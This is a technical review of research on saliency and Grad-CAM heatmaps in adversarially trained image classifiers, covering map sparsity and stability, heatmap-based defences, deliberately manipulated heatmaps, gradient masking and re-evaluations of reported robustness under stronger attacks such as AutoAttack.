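Most observations concern input gradients, not Grad-CAM. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times at each of several attack budgets and measured the input gradients on test images. Adversarial training reduced the total size of the gradients, and larger budgets gave sparser maps, with more pixel values near zero. Even a budget small enough to leave clean accuracy about the same made the maps sparser. Published ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

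Maps from adversarially trained networks can also be harder to manipulate. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) altered one image to make its map resemble another image's, then measured the remaining distance between the two maps. A larger distance means a more robust explanation. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, increasing the weight of the robustness term from 0 to 10 raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 34.9% and almost doubled the remaining distance, from 6.2 to 11.6.

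The same experiments also show that the link is loose. Ordinary adversarial training gave the same small network almost the same robust accuracy, 35.1%, but a remaining distance of only 6.9, barely above the undefended network's 6.2.

Much of the evidence on whether Grad-CAM heatmaps and robustness move together consists of example pictures. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a robust teacher trains a smaller student, the student's predictions help refine the teacher, and the refined teacher trains the student further. The losses that CARD adds compare class probabilities and don't use heatmaps. Even so, in the paper's Grad-CAM examples for attacked CIFAR-100 images, the CARD student's heatmaps concentrate on the object, while those of several other students highlight scattered regions or the background.

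If these examples are typical, training can improve Grad-CAM heatmaps without using them, as expected if clean maps are a by-product of robustness. But the examples don't measure how closely heatmap quality tracks robustness. On CIFAR-100, CARD raises the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 student by only 0.4 or 0.8 points, depending on the method it builds on, so two models' heatmaps may look strikingly different even when the models differ very little in robustness.

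### Why the maps become sparse

Lunk and colleagues attribute sparsity to the form of the attack budget. Consider a linear classifier with the score $w\cdot x$, whose input gradient is the weight vector $w$. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on attacked images therefore acts like a penalty on that sum, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Suppose an image has two pixels with values (2, 1), and the classifier needs a score of 2. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both give that score, but their absolute sums are 1 and 1.2. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower the score by 0.10 for the first pair and 0.12 for the second. Adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier toward the first pair, which uses only one pixel.

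The theorem by Lunk and colleagues extends this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It lets the training set and the hidden layer grow without limit while the attack budget shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. The trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among all such classifiers, has the smallest value of

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,p(x)\,dx+\alpha\,C(f).$$

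The integral averages the size of the input gradient over the distribution $p$ of images, $C(f)$ measures the complexity of the function $f$, and α is a constant. The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training similar to TRADES. It doesn't cover deep networks, although the measurements on ResNets agree with it.

If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the corresponding penalty is on the Euclidean length of the gradient. In the two-pixel example, this penalty favours (0.8, 0.4), with a length of 0.89, over (1, 0), with a length of 1. In the experiments, adversarial training with a Euclidean budget didn't make the maps sparser. Since this training still makes networks robust to perturbations of limited Euclidean length, a network can become more robust without its maps becoming sparser.

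This account also suggests that defence depends on the gradient's total size, which a map no longer shows once it is rescaled. Sparsity is only one way to reduce that size.

### Steadier under noise, but not by every measure

A map's stability, meaning how little it changes when the image changes slightly, is a separate property from its sparsity. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied input gradients and integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). When they added random noise that didn't change the prediction, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks.

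A measure called relative output stability gave the opposite result. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores and takes the worst case over nearby images with the same predicted class:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(H(x)-H(x')\big)/H(x)\big\|}{\|s(x)-s(x')\|}.$$

Here $H$ is the map, the division by $H(x)$ is done pixel by pixel, and $s$ contains the class scores. A tiny minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero. Lower values of the metric are better. The table gives the results for input gradients. Sparsity ranges from 0 (all pixels equal) to 1 (a single pixel has all the weight). The smoothed networks are a third version, explained below.

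| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Sparsity | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
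| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training worsens ROS on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can change even when the scores hardly do, but ROS is a ratio of map change to score change, so it can also rise when the maps become steadier. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 100% and its scores by 0.5, for a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 60% and 0.2, the ratio rises to 3. Sparse maps also have many pixels near zero, where even a tiny change is large in relative terms. The worse values may therefore partly reflect steadier scores and sparser maps.

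The paper's theory gives a stronger reason to separate steady maps from robust predictions. For a model with one layer, $f(x)=h(w\cdot x)$, it proves that the input gradient changes by at most

$$\sup|h''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|.$$

How steady the map is therefore depends on the curvature $h''$, which is how quickly the slope changes. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its input gradient is the same for every image, and no attack can change it. The classifier can still be easy to fool, even though its map is perfectly stable. If it has 100 weights of size 0.1, an attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.03 can change the score by 0.3, enough to reverse any prediction with a score of 0.2.

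Bhusal and colleagues also tried to make the maps of adversarially trained networks steadier. After an early layer, they added a block that blurs each feature map and adds a mixture of the blurred maps back to the originals. This made the maps steadier under noise and improved ROS, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10. It brought no clear gain in robust accuracy, which changed by about one point or less in either direction.

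The blurring changes the network itself, so this is an indirect test of a heatmap loss. The accuracies under attack are also uncertain. The CIFAR-10 training budget was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and 54.3% accuracy at that budget would be implausibly high. The test attack probably used a smaller budget or was too weak.

People may still read the steadier maps as a sign of a better network. In the same study, 65 graduate students rated from 1 to 5 how well each map explained the network's decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for the smoothed ones. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the smoothed networks were no more robust than the adversarially trained ones.

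### Changing the maps during adversarial training

The 2024 study by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing a heatmap loss, because it adds a map term to adversarial training and pushes it in both directions. The term compares the map $I$ of an image with that of a noisy copy:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\|I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\|.$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked image and ζ is random noise. With λ = 50,000, training makes the maps steadier under noise. With λ = −3,000, it rewards unsteady maps. In the main experiment, the map is the input gradient multiplied by the pixel values. To evaluate the maps, Chen and colleagues chose 150 representative test images and attacked all 22,350 ordered pairs. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a small network with three convolutional layers and for ResNet-18, with map distances in units of 10⁻⁷:

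| Network | Map term | Distance before map attack | Distance after it | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 16.9 | 6.9 | 64.85% | 35.11% |
| Small | Steadier | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64.94% | 35.25% |
| Small | Less steady | 19.0 | 7.6 | 64.56% | 34.86% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 32.0 | 21.9 | 67.22% | 29.09% |
| ResNet-18 | Steadier | 12.0 | 8.0 | 66.68% | 29.69% |
| ResNet-18 | Less steady | 70.2 | 36.3 | 39.17% | 29.32% |

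The distance after the attack varies almost sixfold for the small network and more than fourfold for ResNet-18, while robust accuracy varies by less than a percentage point. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust explanations and robust predictions need not go together. Surprisingly, the term that makes maps steadier under noise also makes them easier to turn into another image's map.

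Much of that surprise comes from how they measure success. The steadier term also reduces the distance between the maps before the attack, so the attacker has less to cover. In the small network, the attack removes 59% of the distance without the term, 64% with the steadier version and 60% with the less steady one. By this relative measure, the explanations are about equally robust in all three networks. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence about robust explanations than its headline suggests. But it shows that a loss term can change the maps a great deal without changing robust accuracy, which matters more for heatmap defences.

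One set of results doesn't fit this conclusion. When Chen and colleagues used the plain input gradient as the map, the steadier term raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 29.09% to 37.69% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. In the small network, the same term lowered accuracy under PGD by 5.4 points and clean accuracy by 12 points. Chen and colleagues describe the robust accuracies as similar, but these differences are as large as many of the gains reported in papers on heatmap losses. Without AutoAttack results or repeated runs, it's unclear whether the ResNet-18 gain is real.

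The training was also weak, at only 25 epochs, and ResNet-18 reached about 29% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 51.81% for the 2026 baseline given earlier. On Fashion-MNIST, the small network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones (73.98% against 62.85%), which suggests a fault in the test. As the formula is written, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, while the attacks that a defence has to resist change each pixel by at most 8/255. A term that compares clean images with attacked ones, like those in Int2 and attention pairing, might have a different effect.

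### Retraining a network to show a false heatmap

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) deliberately changed Grad-CAM heatmaps to test whether they could be trusted. They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and retrained them with a classification loss plus λ times a map term. One map term is the mean squared distance between the heatmap and a fixed mask that marks an uninformative part of the image, such as its border. This loss has the same form as one that trains a network's heatmap to match a useful mask, but its target is useless.

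In one version, the manipulated heatmaps highlighted the border of the picture even when the object was in the centre. Other versions lowered the values of the pixels that had been most important, or moved the centre of the heatmap as far as possible from its original position. The most elaborate version used composite pictures of an elephant and a fire engine to train the network to swap the two classes' heatmaps. The manipulation carried over to the whole validation set, and often also changed heatmaps from explanation methods that the loss had not targeted. Accuracy on clean images fell by only about two percentage points, and top-5 accuracy by about one.

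Although their heatmaps highlighted the border, as the mask required, the retrained networks must still have used the objects, because the borders of ImageNet photographs contain too little information to identify a thousand classes with nearly the original accuracy. The heatmaps therefore no longer showed the evidence behind the predictions.

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, changed the network's architecture as well as its weights. This let them produce any Grad-CAM heatmap they wanted while keeping accuracy essentially the same. They also built a network that gives a false heatmap only when the image contains a particular pattern.

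A heatmap can change while every prediction stays the same. Suppose a network ends in pooling and one linear layer, and its heatmaps for the true and the wrong class are (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Someone then adds a feature map that has the values (0, 0, 90) for every image and counts equally towards both classes. The heatmaps become (3, 1, 90) and (0, 1, 90), so both are now highest in the third cell. Both scores rise by 90, so the margin is still 3 and the class probabilities don't change. This is true for every clean or attacked image, so robust accuracy doesn't change either.

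The same change can satisfy a loss that compares clean and attacked heatmaps after min-max scaling. Suppose an attack changes the true-class heatmap from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0):

| | Clean heatmap, scaled | Attacked heatmap, scaled | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (1, 0.33, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| With the extra feature map | (0.02, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.02 |

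The heatmap term falls by about 97% with no gain in robustness. Without the scaling, the extra feature map would cancel out of the comparison, and the distance would be 2 in both cases. Adding such a map therefore can't lower an unscaled loss that compares a network's own clean and attacked heatmaps. It could still lower a loss that uses an external mask, because a feature map that highlights the masked region could match the mask without affecting the choice of class.

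None of this proves that heatmap defences exploit such loopholes. Heo and colleagues chose targets that conflict with the useful evidence, so their networks could reach a low loss only by producing heatmaps that didn't reflect their decisions. When the target marks useful evidence, relying on that evidence may be the easiest way to match the target. A defence also trains the network on attacked images, which rewards robustness directly. But a low heatmap loss doesn't show whether the network relies on the marked evidence or only produces a heatmap that matches the target.

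### The reply from randomisation tests

Two tests proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) provide evidence that Grad-CAM heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned.

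Grad-CAM and plain input gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which removes negative values at each ReLU as it computes the gradient, failed, and its maps hardly changed even after the weights were randomized. Grad-CAM's result was mixed, because on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, it was grouped with the methods that failed by one measure of visual similarity.

Passing these tests shows that a Grad-CAM heatmap isn't just an outline of whatever is in the picture. The network could learn almost nothing from a loss on such an outline. But the tests check only that the heatmap changes when the weights do, not that it changes with the evidence that decides the prediction. Heo and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM passes the tests and can still be fooled. These findings are compatible, because retraining can alter a heatmap only if the heatmap depends on the weights.

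Adebayo and colleagues also warn against judging maps by eye, and their warning applies to the example heatmaps in CARD and many other papers on defences. They tested integrated gradients by randomising a network's layers, starting from the top. The ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost almost all correlation with the original as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the shape of a bird remained visible even after they had randomised several blocks. A map can therefore outline the object clearly even when the network can no longer recognise anything.

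## Re-testing the reported gains with stronger attacks

Robust accuracy can rise because a network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding harmful perturbations. Most of the gains reported for heatmap terms were measured with PGD, which follows the network's gradients and works poorly when they don't lead to such perturbations.

### How gradient masking defeats PGD

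A network masks its gradients when they lead an attack away from harmful perturbations within the budget. Suppose an attacker can vary a number $t$ between 0 and 8, and the classifier errs only when $t$ is above 6. The loss rises until $t$ = 2, falls until $t$ = 3, and then rises all the way to 8. If PGD starts at 0.5 and takes steps of 1, it moves to 1.5 and then 2.5, where the slope points back, so it alternates between those two values however many steps it takes. With steps of 4, it jumps to 4.5 and then reaches 8. With steps of 1, it also reaches 8 if it starts above 3.

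Gradients can also vanish. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 50 doesn't change its predictions, so it can't make the network more robust. But it turns a margin of 4 into 200, and the wrong class's probability, about $e^{-200}$, is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. One of AutoAttack's two PGD variants avoids this problem by using a loss that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number.

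Heatmap loss terms need checking for gradient masking because they can change the gradients that PGD uses. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels combines the derivatives of the score with respect to the feature maps and the derivatives of the feature maps with respect to the pixels. Grad-CAM's weights are averages of the first set, so a Grad-CAM loss can reshape it. In a ResNet, the last layer's weights fix that set, and the loss mainly changes how the feature maps respond to the pixels. IGAM and similar methods train the input gradient directly. PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so it would fail if they pointed in unhelpful directions or rounded to zero, but not if they only became smaller.

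The training objective also doesn't favour real robustness over a weakened attack. Most methods compute the heatmap term on images that PGD finds, so the term falls whenever PGD finds only harmless perturbations, even if harmful ones exist. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018), which describes an early defence of this kind, shows the attention maps of two attacked CIFAR-10 images moving back onto the object during training as confidence in the correct class rises. Either real robustness or a weakened attack would produce this pattern.

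### What the usual checks can detect

The simplest check is to run the attack for longer, with several step sizes and many random starting points. If accuracy keeps falling, the original attack had not converged. Accuracy under single-step attacks is especially weak evidence of robustness. When Chen and colleagues tested EGAT, most of the networks they compared kept at least 50% accuracy under FGSM even at the largest perturbation budget, but a multi-step version with momentum brought most of EGAT's competitors close to zero at a smaller budget.

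A larger budget should also lower accuracy, since it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. At a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier should beat guessing. Li and colleagues' combination of attention and logit pairing still scored 82% at that budget on four ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 25%, so the attack was clearly too weak. Boopathy and colleagues checked Int and Int2 for two symptoms of masking: accuracy that doesn't fall as the budget grows, and single-step attacks that beat longer ones. They found neither, but AGKD-BML passed similar checks and still lost 34 points under AutoAttack.

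Some attacks don't need the defended network's gradients. One kind queries the network with many slightly different images and follows the changes that bring it closer to a mistake. Another kind reuses perturbations computed on a different network. If these transferred perturbations succeed more often than ones computed from the defended network's own gradients, those gradients are probably misleading.

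An attacker who knows how the defence works can also change the attack's objective. If the Grad-CAM loss uses a ReLU, the attacker might search for perturbations that add evidence against the true class, because the heatmap term doesn't penalise them. Training with a heatmap term on PGD images may also offer little protection against DeepFool, which left many heatmaps almost unchanged in tests by Lorenz and colleagues.

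### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Logit pairing shows how much an incomplete attack can overstate a defence's robustness. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images and penalised differences between the scores for the two. At a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% without the penalty.

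Their attacks were targeted, meaning that each aimed to make the network predict a particular wrong class. They took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could change a pixel by at most 20/255 in total. With a budget of 16/255, that leaves little room to reverse steps in the wrong direction. The defence passed the transfer check because its accuracy was 46.7% under transferred attacks, well above the 27.9% under direct attack.

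Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the networks that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the original test code significantly reduced accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When the attack could produce any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

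Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps than against an undefended network but still succeeded. They also pointed out that logit pairing computes a classification loss on clean images and trains on targeted attacks, which don't maximize the loss. TRADES also uses a clean classification loss and holds up well under AutoAttack, so that choice alone doesn't make a defense fail.

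Kannan and colleagues told the researchers who ran the re-test that the published figures came from other networks, which had not been released. The re-test therefore shows that the released networks weren't robust, but not how the unreleased ones would have scored.

### How much of the gain survives

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retrained several versions of logit pairing and attacked them with both default and much stronger PGD settings. The default was a single run of 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The strongest attack used many more steps, each larger, and kept the most harmful result from 10,000 random starts on MNIST or 100 on the other datasets. Logit squeezing, a related method that needs less computation, trains on noisy images and penalises large scores, without adversarial examples.

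| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest | Tiny ImageNet, default | Tiny ImageNet, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Half the images attacked | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked, with pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All images attacked | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
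| All attacked, with pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets, twice the usual one, which explains the low accuracies on CIFAR-10.

Logit squeezing has the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under the default attack and the lowest under the strongest one. On MNIST, a gradient-free attack from a single start didn't reveal this weakness, leaving accuracy at 54.1%. Passing one gradient-free test is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss from 10,000 starting points for individual images, and found that for some images PGD succeeded only from a good starting point. If one start in a thousand works, a single run misses the perturbation 99.9% of the time, but 10,000 runs almost always find it.

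Adversarial logit pairing does better, still adding 1.7 to 4.1 points under the strongest attack when half the training images were attacked. When all of them were attacked, the 3-point gain it showed on CIFAR-10 under the default attack disappears, and it brings no clear benefit on any dataset. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues say the remaining gains might come from a distorted loss surface instead of real robustness.

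A penalty on the difference between clean and attacked outputs may partly substitute for a classification loss on attacked images, so it may add little when training already includes that loss. The heatmap methods Int and Int2 gained robustness with a clean classification loss, so they need the same comparison. ATAT and the combined attention and logit pairing both include logit pairing, so part of their reported gain could have the same weakness. Attention pairing alone has better support because its gain over adversarial training was measured under AutoAttack.

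### Retraining on images masked with Grad-CAM

Some work uses heatmaps to change the training images instead of adding a term to the loss. In *Explainability-Driven Defense* (2025), Wang, Uddin and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers, used Grad-CAM heatmaps from a ResNet-50 to help mask the training images, and retrained the network on the masked images. They used no adversarial training. One kind of mask blacks out regions with low heatmap values, and another blurs them. A third darkens regions that the original network's heatmap highlights but the ResNet-50's does not.

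The blurred masks are presented as the best defence against PGD. Accuracies are given at several perturbation budgets, where 0.03 is close to 8/255. CIFAR-10-C is a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Dataset | Budget | Original network | After retraining on blurred masks | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 8.97% | 10.06% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.00% | 10.17% | 10% |
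| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.00% | 10.31% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.00% | 9.89% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 0.11% | 1.09% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.09% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.01 | 12.66% | 8.83% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.05 | 0.60% | 9.20% | 10% |

Under attack, the retrained network does about as well as guessing. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is right 10% of the time, and no attack can lower that. The original network scores 0% because the attacker can turn its correct answers into wrong ones. A rise from 0% to 10% therefore doesn't require any useful robustness.

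The other results support this reading. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays between 9.3% and 10.5% while the budget grows tenfold, although a larger budget should make the attack more effective. With 100 classes, accuracy drops to about 1%, which is what guessing would give. All the percentages are multiples of 1/3,500, so the tests probably used 3,500 images. The standard error at 10% would then be about half a percentage point, which would put every CIFAR-10 result within 1.4 standard errors of guessing. On CIFAR-10-C, the original network is more accurate at the smallest budget.

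It is unclear why the accuracy settles there. The retrained network may give nearly the same answer for every test image, or PGD may push most images into the same class and then stall. Reporting clean accuracy on the same test images and counting how often the network predicts each class would help distinguish these explanations.

The masks based on the difference between two heatmaps don't help against PGD either. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, accuracy is 8.26% with them and 8.91% without, and it is zero for both networks at every larger budget. Under FGSM, accuracy is up to about two points higher with the masks. But the original network's accuracy under FGSM rises with the budget, from 7.06% at 0.04 to 9.56% at 0.10, which suggests that large single steps overshoot the most harmful perturbations.

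### Which heatmap methods have been tested with AutoAttack

According to *ZeroGrad* (2021), many earlier defences had much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under the attacks commonly used to test them. The table shows how far this applies to the main methods that match heatmaps or input gradients. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except for TGA-ZSR's, which are averages over 16 datasets at 1/255, and EGAT's, which are for eight domains at about 5/255. A dash means the main results include no such test.

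| Method | Accuracy under PGD | PGD steps | AutoAttack | Attack aimed at the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Int2-Adv | 33.5% | 200 | – | Yes, but without robust accuracy |
| Attention pairing | 53.0% | 7 | 48.4% | – |
| ATAT | 63.81% | 20 | – | – |
| AGKD-BML, two-step training | 71.02% | 20 | 37.07% | – |
| AGKD-BML, seven-step training | 57.30% | 20 | 50.59% | – |
| IGAM, interpolated images | 43.0% | 100 | – | – |
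| Input gradients of a robust teacher, pruned | 58.0% | 100 | 54.71% | – |
| TGA-ZSR | 42.09% | 100 | 30.86% | – |
| EGAT | 42.40–98.23% | 10 | – | – |

Where both results exist, accuracy is 3 to 34 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the PGD figures for ATAT and EGAT can't be corrected by subtracting a typical amount. Part of the variation comes from the number of PGD steps, but TGA-ZSR's accuracy was still 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

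A network can resist attacks on its heatmaps better than another network and still be easier to fool. One of the heatmap attacks by Boopathy and colleagues is designed to change the true-class heatmap as much as possible, and they scored resistance to it by the rank correlation between the cells of the clean and attacked heatmaps. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, this correlation was 0.913 for Int and 0.857 for adversarial training, but Int's accuracy under ordinary PGD was ten points lower, at 79% against 89%.

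### An outside test of CAM-guided training

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, retrained pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART), a related method by another group, and tested it with AutoAttack. PART reduces the training attack's budget outside the regions highlighted by CAM-type heatmaps. Their own method, SIP-AT, instead leaves the important pixels unattacked during training. The version in the table finds those pixels from the input gradients of an adversarially trained network.

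The test attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The figures are averages over five training runs. CUB contains bird photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | PART | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 28.40% | 34.89% | 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 45.52% | 33.84% | 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 14.76% | 14.48% | 11.79% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 17.23% | 14.78% | 13.00% |
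| CUB, ResNet-50 | 4.59% | 4.19% | 1.64% |
| CUB, DenseNet-121 | 5.68% | 4.85% | 1.69% |

PART beats plain adversarial training in only one of the six cases. In that case the baseline reached only 28.40%, while the 2026 baseline for the same kind of network reached 46.74%. Redgrave and Czajka's training settings may also have been a poor fit for PART, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is slightly lower with the larger network. RobustBench avoids this problem by testing networks trained by each defence's own developers.

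The two methods use their maps in opposite ways, yet they gain almost the same amount with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and both lose heavily with WideResNet-34. Both use a weaker training attack, which could explain both results even if the content of the maps contributed nothing. This explanation fits the results on bird photographs less well, because SIP-AT with masks drawn by people reached 5.04% on ResNet-50, about three times its accuracy with automatic maps and slightly above adversarial training. But the two kinds of mask may also protect different numbers of pixels.

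The ranking also depends on the test budget. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SIP-AT is 3.4 points more accurate than adversarial training at 1/255 but 3.0 points less accurate at 8/255. A heatmap method tested only at a small budget could therefore appear more robust than adversarial training but do worse at the usual budget.

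## What heatmap losses cost in clean accuracy

A network trained with a heatmap term is usually less accurate on unattacked images than an ordinary network. Most of that loss comes from adversarial training, which costs accuracy with or without heatmaps. If $a$ is clean accuracy, the total loss is

$$\big(a_{\text{ordinary}}-a_{\text{adversarial}}\big)+\big(a_{\text{adversarial}}-a_{\text{with term}}\big).$$

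The first bracket is the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, and the second is the clean accuracy lost to the heatmap term. Measuring the second requires a matched ablation, in which the two networks differ only in whether their training loss includes the heatmap term.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy substantially, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the images. In tests by Redgrave and Czajka, it lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 91.67% to 74.39% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.90% to 53.98% on CIFAR-100. On photographs of 200 bird species, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 73.72% to 34.63%, perhaps because the species differ in fine details that small perturbations can hide.

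Comparing a defence only with ordinary training doesn't separate the effect of its heatmap terms on clean accuracy from the effect of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, ATAT's clean accuracy is 3.1 points lower than that of ordinary training and 4.6 points higher than that of adversarial training. But ATAT also differs from adversarial training in ways other than its heatmap terms, so the 4.6-point difference doesn't isolate their effect.

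### The KIT study of attacks on explanations

*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a matched ablation. It studies attackers who manipulate Grad-CAM heatmaps, for example to hide that they have changed a prediction. It compares PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART with versions that add heatmap terms, called X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART. All three heatmap versions use the heatmaps of the original, undefended network as targets. X-TRADES and X-MART also penalise differences between the current network's clean and attacked heatmaps.

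The table gives averages over three ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The defended networks all trained on ordinary attacks, which don't use the heatmap. The last column shows accuracy under an attack designed to change the prediction but not the heatmap.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | PGD that preserves the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
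| PGD adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| X-PGD-AT | 69.6% | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 41.2% | 31.2% |
| X-TRADES | 78.3% | 32.8% | 22.0% |
| MART | 74.6% | 49.1% | 38.0% |
| X-MART | 70.2% | 47.5% | 35.6% |

All three versions with heatmap terms have lower accuracy than their plain counterparts, both on clean data and under both attacks. X-PGD-AT loses 22.3 points of clean accuracy, 15.8 from adversarial training and 6.5 from the heatmap term and the other changes that came with it.

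The last column is the better measure of robustness. An attack that must also preserve the heatmap can't be stronger than the best attack without that restriction, so the ordinary attack must have missed many perturbations. It apparently took only seven steps, while the heatmap-preserving attack took 500. The longer attack also reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero while barely changing the heatmaps, which had a 0.997 correlation with the clean ones. Hahnemann and colleagues don't state which class these heatmaps explain, but the result shows how easily a prediction can change while the heatmap stays nearly the same.

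The comparison isn't fully matched. The versions with heatmap terms trained on batches of 1,000 images and the plain ones on batches of 128, and Hahnemann and colleagues tuned the learning rates and loss weights separately. Results from a fourth method in the study, RAR, suggest that these settings matter more than the heatmaps do. RAR has the same batch size and learning rate as X-PGD-AT, but it uses a different target, the current network's own clean heatmap, and gives its heatmap term a quarter of the weight. Yet both methods have 69.6% clean accuracy, and under ordinary PGD RAR has 40.9% and X-PGD-AT 41.0%. If the heatmap term had caused the drop in clean accuracy, such different versions of it would probably have had different effects.

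X-PGD-AT adds a loss term that penalises the mean squared difference between its heatmaps for attacked images and the original network's heatmaps for clean images. The term also failed to reduce this difference, which averaged 0.061 on test images, slightly more than the 0.055 for adversarial training without it.

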